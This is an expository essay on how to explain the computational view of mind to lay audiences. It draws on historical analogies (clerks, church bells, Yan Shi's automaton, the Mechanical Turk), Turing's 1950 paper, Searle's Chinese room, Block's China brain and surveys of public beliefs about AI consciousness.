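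Seth later worked with researchers at Google DeepMind and elsewhere on a way to compare such views. Their paper, *From cacophony to hierarchy* (Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues, 2026), concludes that people disagree about conscious AI partly because they disagree about which level of description matters: a system's behaviour, its computations, its physical causes and effects, or its organisation as a living body. In the paper's illustrative calculations, the probability that a current language model can be conscious ranges from below 1 percent to about 80 percent, depending on which level the user favours and how they read the evidence. The paper warns that this range shows only how much the answer depends on assumptions. Lerchner's argument that symbols need a conscious mapmaker is part of the same disagreement, because he denies that computations are the level that matters.

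### Could a clock or a telegraph replace a brain?

Some of the older comparisons also implied that a machine could stand in for living tissue. Descartes imagined a mechanical ape that nobody could tell from a real one, which amounts to replacing a whole animal, though he denied that this would work for a person. La Mettrie compared people to watches but did not mean the gears literally, so the comparison gave him no way to say what a replacement would have to preserve for thought to continue. Hobbes came closer by describing reasoning as reckoning, because people can reckon with pebbles, wheels or ink.

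In 2023 a team led by Grégoire Courtine and Jocelyne Bloch described a man who had been partly paralysed since a cycling accident. Implants over his brain sent signals by radio to a portable computer, which controlled electrodes on his spinal cord, and he could walk more naturally and climb stairs. If nerves were like telegraph wires, a wire should be enough to bridge a damaged one. This system also needed a computer, because the implants picked up the combined activity of many neurons and the computer had to work out from it which movement he intended.

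## Explaining the claim to people without the concept of computation

Most of the evidence for the computational view of mind makes sense only to someone who knows what an algorithm is. Few people in 1700 had that concept, but an explanation could start from things they knew, such as clerks, clocks, church bells and drunkenness. The claim may be harder to explain to people today who know computers only as devices, because "the brain is a computer" makes them think of files, apps and a screen.

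An explainer can use at least five arguments without any technical terms.

| Argument | What the listener must accept | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drink, injury and anaesthesia change the mind | The changes have physical causes | Thinking depends on the body and, with medical evidence, on the brain | Whether the brain computes |
| A clerk can follow rules without understanding the whole | The clerk's results count as intellectual work | A procedure can do such work | Whether brains use procedures |
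| Different instruments can play the same tune | The mind is like the tune, not the instrument | A pattern can stay the same in a new material | Whether the mind is a pattern |
| Someone could replace a brain one part at a time | A substitute could do each part's job | The person would behave as before | Whether the parts compute, and whether feeling would remain |
| A machine does the task in front of the listener | Nobody is secretly operating it | The task does not need a person | How people do it |

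Someone could accept all five and still reasonably doubt the computational view, because the brain might do the same work in another way.

### Drink, ether and a man who could not read

People in 1700 already knew that wine muddles judgement and that a blow to the head can wipe out memories. But followers of Descartes could explain this as a soul working badly through a damaged body. A modern listener might compare the brain to a radio, which crackles when a part breaks although the broadcast is fine. Anaesthesia does not refute this view either, since a radio also goes silent when switched off.

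Very specific injuries are harder to explain in this way. In 1892 the French neurologist Jules Dejerine described a man who, after a stroke, could write but could not read, even what he had just written. Damage to a radio does not remove the weather forecast and leave the football results. Someone who believes in a soul could say that it uses one part of the brain for reading and another for writing, but that explanation relies more on the brain and less on the soul. Even so, Dejerine's patient shows only that reading and writing depend partly on different parts of the brain. This does not show that the brain computes, since lungs and kidneys also do different jobs without computing.

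### A clerk who wins without knowing why

In 1951, visitors to the Festival of Britain could play the game of Nim against a computer. *Five 1951 BBC Broadcasts on Automatic Calculating Machines* (Jones, 2004) describes a simple version with 13 counters. The players take turns removing one, two or three counters, and whoever takes the last one wins. The first player can always win by taking one counter and then following this table.

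| The opponent takes | You take |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 |

The first move leaves 12 counters, and each pair of moves after that removes four, so the person with the table always takes the last counter. A child using the table will win even without knowing why it works. Someone explaining this in 1700 could have used pebbles, and the listener could have played both sides.

Whoever wrote the table understood the game, as a listener may point out, but a procedure can also improve without anyone choosing its moves. In 1961 Donald Michie, a British researcher without access to a computer, used 304 matchboxes to build a machine that played noughts and crosses. Each box stood for a position and contained coloured beads, one colour for each possible move. Michie opened the box for the current position, drew a bead at random and played the matching move. After a win he added beads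 of the colours he had played, and after a loss he removed them. The boxes gradually came to play well. Michie had to invent the procedure for adding and removing beads, but he did not have to specify which moves were good.

Teachers use similar methods. In the 1990s Tim Bell, Ian Witten and Michael Fellows developed *Computer Science Unplugged*, a set of lessons that need no computer. In one, six children each hold a number and walk along lines chalked on the ground. Wherever two children meet, the one with the smaller number leaves to the left and the other to the right. If the lines cross in the right places, the children finish in order, although nobody has compared all six numbers. Christian Brackmann and colleagues tested such lessons on 73 primary-school pupils in Madrid in 2017. Pupils who had the lessons improved more on a test of computational thinking than pupils who did not. The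 test measured the pupils' skill with procedures, not their beliefs about their own minds.

These examples make it easy to accept that a procedure can win a small game. A listener may still agree with Descartes that only reason is a universal instrument, and that no set of rules could hold a conversation. This was a reasonable view until language models could hold conversations.

### One tune, many instruments

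People compared the soul to music long before computers existed. In Plato's *Phaedo*, Simmias compares it to the tuning of a lyre, which disappears when the lyre breaks. Another character, Echecrates, says this idea has always appealed to him. Socrates objects that the soul can oppose the body, as when a thirsty person refuses to drink, but a tuning cannot oppose the strings.

Simmias argued that the soul depends on one particular body. Someone who explains the mind by saying that a flute and a violin can play the same tune is arguing almost the opposite, that what matters can move to a different body. Neither comparison involves computation, since a tune does not turn inputs into outputs.

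People in 1700 knew a musical machine that comes a little closer. In many church towers of the Low Countries, pegs on a turning drum made the bells play. The pegs served as instructions, and the keeper could move them to change the tune while keeping the same drum and bells. But nothing that happened in the town affected what the bells played, whereas a clerk playing Nim responds to the opponent.

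Lancaster University's *Machine Functionalism*, a set of lecture notes for beginners, explains the separation of pattern and material with a desktop computer that adds 4 and 69. One can describe the same process as switches going on and off or as the machine adding. The notes' second example is a brain calculating how near a bull is, which one could also describe as neurons firing. This makes the claim easy to understand, but it assumes that the brain calculates. As Searle would point out, one can also describe a nail going into wood in two ways.

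The comparison with music has another weakness. A flute and a violin can play the same notes but sound different. Whether two chess players have chosen the same move depends only on what corresponds to the notes, so the difference in sound does not matter for thinking. Someone who believes that feeling depends on living tissue could say that feeling is more like the sound of the violin.

### Parts, copies and the beliefs people already hold

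The ship of Theseus puzzle prepares a listener for the idea of gradual replacement. The Athenians replaced the ship's rotten planks one by one, and philosophers argued whether it was still the same ship. Hobbes made the puzzle harder by supposing that someone kept the old planks and built a second ship from them.

People's reactions to such cases can mislead. *Is Mind-Uploading Possible?* (Brown 2024) distinguishes three ways of moving a mind to a computer. Surgeons could replace neurons one by one, slice up and scan the whole brain, or scan it and leave it intact. Brown thinks these methods prompt different intuitions about whether the person survives. But all three could end with the same program running on the same computer. The different reactions therefore concern whether the computer would be *you* and cannot settle whether it would think. In a large 2020 survey of professional philosophers,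 about 54 percent of those who answered leaned towards calling an upload death and 27 percent towards survival, but a philosopher could choose "death" and still believe that the copy thinks.

Many listeners also doubt that copying a body would copy the mind. *The illusion of the mind–body divide is attenuated in males* reports that people expect a replica of someone's body to have that person's scar but not their knowledge. In 2012, Bruce Hood and colleagues found a similar pattern in young children after tricking them into thinking a machine had duplicated a live hamster. The children were more willing to believe that the second hamster had the first one's broken tooth than that it knew a child's name. If knowledge is a state of the brain, an exact physical copy should have the knowledge too.

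*The “Hard Problem of Consciousness” Arises from Human Psychology* contrasts these answers with what people say about death, where they more often expect knowledge and other mental traits to survive than bodily ones. The two findings are consistent if people think of knowledge as separate from the body, so that it can survive the body's death but isn't duplicated when the body is copied.

The evidence across cultures is mixed. *Proximate and ultimate causes of supernatural beliefs* describes a study in which Suzanne Hoogeveen and Michiel van Elk told more than 10,000 people in 24 countries about a grandmother who had died, then asked questions such as whether she could still be hungry or still love someone. People said more often that her mental states continued than that her bodily states did. Clark Barrett and colleagues asked similar questions in six populations in 2021 and found the same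 difference, but most answers were not dualist. Both findings can be true. If 30 percent of people said that the grandmother could still love and 10 percent said that she could still be hungry, there would be a clear difference even though most people thought that both had stopped.

So an explainer should not assume that everyone is naturally a dualist. *Conceptions about the mind-body problem and their relations to afterlife beliefs* (Riekki, Lindeman and Lipsanen, 2013) reports a web survey of 850 people in which belief in a separate mind was strongly associated with being religious and believing in an afterlife. Dualists who hold these beliefs may have another reason to resist the computational view, since accepting it may mean giving up their religious beliefs or their belief in an afterlife as well.

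Familiarity may also matter, and a lifetime of stories might persuade people more than a single argument would. In studies with 952 participants, published in 2018, Michael Laakasuo and colleagues found that people who knew more science fiction approved more of uploading minds. This is a correlation, and participants judged whether uploading is morally acceptable, not whether it would work.

### Yan Shi's singer

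A Chinese tale in Book 5 of the *Liezi*, a Daoist work traditionally attributed to Lie Yukou, describes an audience watching a working machine. The text took its final form in the fourth century CE, though some of its material may be centuries older. The translation used here is Lionel Giles's from 1912.

A craftsman named Yan Shi visits King Mu with a companion, and the king asks who the man is. Yan Shi answers that he made him. The figure sings in tune when Yan Shi touches its chin and dances in time when he touches its hand. Then it winks at the king's concubines. The angry king is about to have Yan Shi killed, so Yan Shi quickly pulls the figure apart to show that it is only leather, wood, glue and paint.

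The king finds a complete set of artificial organs inside the figure and tries removing them. Without the heart it cannot speak, without the liver it cannot see, and without the kidneys it cannot walk. This is the argument from injury applied to a machine, but the tale mentions no brain. The storyteller knew that abilities depend on organs but, by modern standards, linked these abilities to the wrong ones.

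The wink convinces the king that he is looking at a man, and he changes his mind only when the dismantling reveals the materials. He then wonders whether human skill can equal the Creator's, but not whether he is himself a machine. A demonstration can thus make people admire the inventor without changing what they think about themselves.

The tale is fiction, so it can only show what a storyteller thought an audience would find believable. In a Buddhist version with a similar plot, the mechanical man is made of 360 pieces, and the king is astonished that he got angry at wood. *Oneself as Another*, a study of such figures in Buddhist literature, shows that writers drew opposite lessons from them. Buddhists argued that a wooden man walks without a soul inside it, so a person can too. Some of their opponents argued that a wooden man moves only because somebody makes it move, so something must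 also move a person's body. Both arguments start from a reasonable point about puppets, but neither shows that the same is true of people.

A demonstration also shows what a machine can do only if nobody is cheating. From 1770 Wolfgang von Kempelen exhibited the Mechanical Turk, a supposed chess-playing automaton. He opened its doors to show the audience clockwork, but a human player was hiding inside. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe correctly argued that a person was operating it, but one of his reasons was wrong. He thought a real chess machine would win every game, when in fact such a machine can lose.

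### Turing's rule book and Jefferson's sonnet

By 1949 working computers existed, and the British public had read about "electronic brains" in the newspapers. That June the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson argued against the comparison in a lecture, *The mind of mechanical man* (Jefferson, 1949). He said a machine would equal a brain only if it could write a sonnet "because of thoughts and emotions felt", and know that it had written it. He thought that if people say radio valves think, "we may despair of language". When a reporter from *The Times* asked Turing to comment, he replied that he would not rule out machines writing even sonnets, though a machine's sonnet would be "better appreciated by another machine".

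Turing gave a fuller answer the next year in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), which explains the digital computer to readers who had probably never seen one. He starts with a human computer who has paper, a book of rules, and "no authority to deviate from them in any detail". In the machine, a store replaces the paper and the book, another part does the individual operations, and a control makes sure they happen in the right order.

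Turing explains repeated instructions without mentioning electronics. A mother wants her son Tommy to call at the cobbler's every morning to see whether her shoes are ready. She could ask him each day, or she could put up a notice in the hall that tells him to call, and to destroy the notice once he has the shoes. The notice covers any number of visits and includes the condition for stopping. He also mentions Babbage's engine, which was to be entirely mechanical, so that readers will not think electricity is what computers and brains have in common.

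Turing responds to Jefferson by imagining an oral examination in which a machine is asked whether "a spring day" would do as well as "a summer's day" in the first line of its sonnet, and it answers that it wouldn't scan. Turing doubts that Jefferson would call the machine "an easy contrivance" if it kept answering this well. He adds that nobody can directly observe anyone else's thoughts, so people usually adopt the polite convention that everyone thinks.

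The reply works well against the claim that a machine could only repeat recorded phrases. It is weaker against Jefferson's demand that a machine have feelings, since sensible answers about a sonnet do not prove that anyone enjoyed writing it. Turing admits that consciousness is mysterious, but does not think we need to solve the mystery to decide whether machines think.

Turing was openly trying to persuade. In *Can machines think?*, Gonçalves quotes the logician Robin Gandy, a close friend of Turing's, who remembered the article as "propaganda" more than a deep contribution to philosophy. Turing read parts of it aloud to Gandy with a smile and sometimes a giggle.

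It did not win over Jefferson, who opposed Turing again in the BBC discussion *Can Automatic Calculating Machines Be Said To Think?* in January 1952. About 100,000 people listened, according to IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game*. Some objected that thinking is a gift from God to man, or that a computer could never be more than "a cleverly constructed mass of metal". Of the listeners the BBC polled, 54 percent rated the broadcast A or A+, which doesn't mean that they agreed with Turing.

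Even people who understood computers disagreed about what to conclude from them. In the BBC talks from May and June 1951 that Jones describes, Douglas Hartree, an expert on calculating machines, told listeners that a computer follows instructions "literally and blindly". Max Newman, who had started the computer project in Manchester, said a machine obeys an instruction as a train obeys the points on a railway line. But he also said a programmer may be unable to predict what a short program will do. Turing thought this left room for a machine to be original.

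In his own talk in that series, Turing said that if brains are a sort of machine, a suitably programmed computer will behave like a brain. This argument had a gap, because a sceptical listener would reject the premise that brains are machines. The critic Martin Armstrong, who reviewed the talk, complained that saying a machine thinks amounts to defining thought as a mechanical process.

Turing found that people did not believe him when he told them what computers could do without describing how they were built. When he described a method by which a machine might do something impressive, they thought the method was "really rather base" and were no longer impressed. Showing the mechanism can prevent disbelief, but it may also make what the machine does seem unimpressive.

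Conversation with a machine seems to affect people more than either kind of description. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen had people chat for five minutes with both a person and a language model, then say which was the person. They judged GPT-4.5 to be the person 73 percent of the time when it was instructed to adopt a human persona. In a survey of 300 Americans published in 2024, Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming found that 67 percent thought ChatGPT might have at least some capacity for experience. People who used it more tended to give it higher ratings. The 67 percent includes everyone who gave a rating above the lowest, so many may have had only a slight suspicion.

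In 2024, Noemi Dreksler and colleagues asked 838 members of the American public and 582 AI researchers how likely it was that AI systems with subjective experience would exist by given dates. The median estimates for 2034 were 30 percent among the public and 25 percent among the researchers. For 2100, they were 60 and 70 percent. The two groups differed little, although the researchers knew far more about how the systems work.

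None of this is good evidence that chatbots feel anything. In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a program that mostly turned people's statements into questions. His secretary had watched him work on it for months, yet after a few exchanges she asked him to leave the room. ELIZA was persuasive even though it did almost nothing that anyone would call understanding. The surveys also recorded what people believed without testing which of the five arguments had changed anyone's mind.

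### The clerk turns against the claim

Searle's best-known objection, the Chinese room, uses the same materials as Turing's explanation. In his 1980 version, a man who knows no Chinese sits alone in a room with a rule book in English. People outside send in questions written in Chinese. The man looks up the shapes of the characters, copies out the ones the book prescribes and sends them back. His answers are as good as a Chinese speaker's, but he understands neither the questions nor his answers. Searle argues that a computer running the same program has nothing that the man lacks, so running a program is not enough for understanding.

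The main reply is that the man is only one part of the system. He does the job of a computer's processor, and the understanding, if there is any, belongs to the man, the book and the paper together. Searle answers that the man could memorise the book and work outdoors, and that he would then be the whole system but still would not understand Chinese.

That answer is less decisive than it looks. If someone asked the man in Chinese whether he likes tea, he might give a sensible answer about tea. If they then asked him in English, he would have no idea that the subject had already come up. Two systems may be using one head, with only one able to report in English. The reply shows that the man's ignorance does not prove that nothing in the room understands, though it does not prove that something does.

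The picture of a man with a book also leaves out how much work he would have to do. A language model with 100 billion weights may need about 100 billion multiplications to produce a single word. If the man did one every ten seconds without stopping, that word would take him about 32,000 years. Searle's argument does not depend on speed, but a listener who imagines a man leafing through a phrase book is judging a system very different from a language model.

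A chess version of the Chinese room separates understanding from the rest of thinking. Turing acted as the clerk in 1952, when he worked through the rules of his own chess program on paper, taking about half an hour per move, and lost to his colleague Alick Glennie. If a clerk who did not know chess followed a better program, the moves would be good whether or not anyone in the room understood them. We therefore learn little from the Chinese room about how a brain chooses a chess move, and much more about whether choosing one is enough for knowing what chess is.

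Ned Block's example, from 1978, replaces neurons with people. Block imagines that the population of China operates an artificial body by radio. Each person has a simple job, such as pressing a button when certain signals arrive, and together they reproduce the organisation of somebody's mind for an hour. According to functionalism, the nation should then have that person's mental states, including any pain. Block thinks it very doubtful that there would be any pain beyond what the individual people feel. (A whole human brain has about 60 neurons for every person now living in China.)

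Functionalists reply that a brain would seem just as unlikely to feel pain if we did not already know that it does. No single neuron feels anything, and nobody watching billions of them exchange chemicals would guess that together they do. Block answers that we have a reason to believe that brains feel pain, since we have brains and feel pain, but no such reason to believe that the nation does. This seems fair, but it leaves open whether the nation feels anything.

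Not everyone shares Block's intuition. In 2010 Bryce Huebner, Michael Bruno and Hagop Sarkissian compared American students with students in Hong Kong and found that reluctance to attribute feelings to groups depends partly on culture. This variation weakens the intuition as evidence, although a majority in either place could still be mistaken.

The Soviet writer Anatoly Dneprov had combined the two ideas by 1961. In his story *The Game*, 1,400 mathematicians in a stadium pass numbers to one another according to simple rules. The next day they learn that they have translated a sentence from Portuguese, a language none of them knew. The organiser concludes that machines do not think. Writers keep arriving at this doubt because people following rules make computation easy to see, and they plainly do not understand the result. Leibniz's visitor to the mill similarly sees wheels moving but nothing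 that explains perception.

It is more honest to keep the clerk as the example and say at the start that it supports a claim about what procedures can do, and that understanding and feeling are separate questions. An explainer could use matchboxes or chalk lines instead, which nobody expects to understand anything, but the listener would then lose the most familiar example of a thinking thing that computes.

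### What people hear in the word "computer"

Even if the brain is a computer, saying so can give people the wrong impression. In *The brain is a computer is a brain*, Baria and Cross (2021) ask whom the comparison helps and harms, rather than whether it is true. They accept that the statement may be literally true under a mathematical definition of "computer", but say that most people don't use the word that way. They point out that a gun is also literally a hole-puncher, but it would be a mistake to advertise it as one.

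Baria and Cross worry that comparing minds to computers leads people to think too little of human minds and trust machines too much. When Stanford's medical centre mishandled its first Covid vaccinations, administrators blamed an "algorithm", and staff chanted against it. It was a fairly simple formula that a few people had designed. Baria and Cross suggest that the staff might have blamed the administrators if the administrators had called it a "formula" instead.

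This is plausible, but the essay presents no new data, and nobody tested the two words on the Stanford staff. Baria and Cross cite experiments in which a change of wording altered people's views on crime and climate change, but these support the claim only indirectly. Their description of AI is also out of date. They wrote that it could outdo people only "in a few respects", before AI systems proved famous theorems and won forecasting contests.

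Their concern gives scientists a reason to choose words carefully, but it has no bearing on whether the brain computes. "The brain carries out procedures" is less memorable than "the brain is a computer", but it is closer to what defenders of the computational view mean. Listeners can also more easily ask which procedures.
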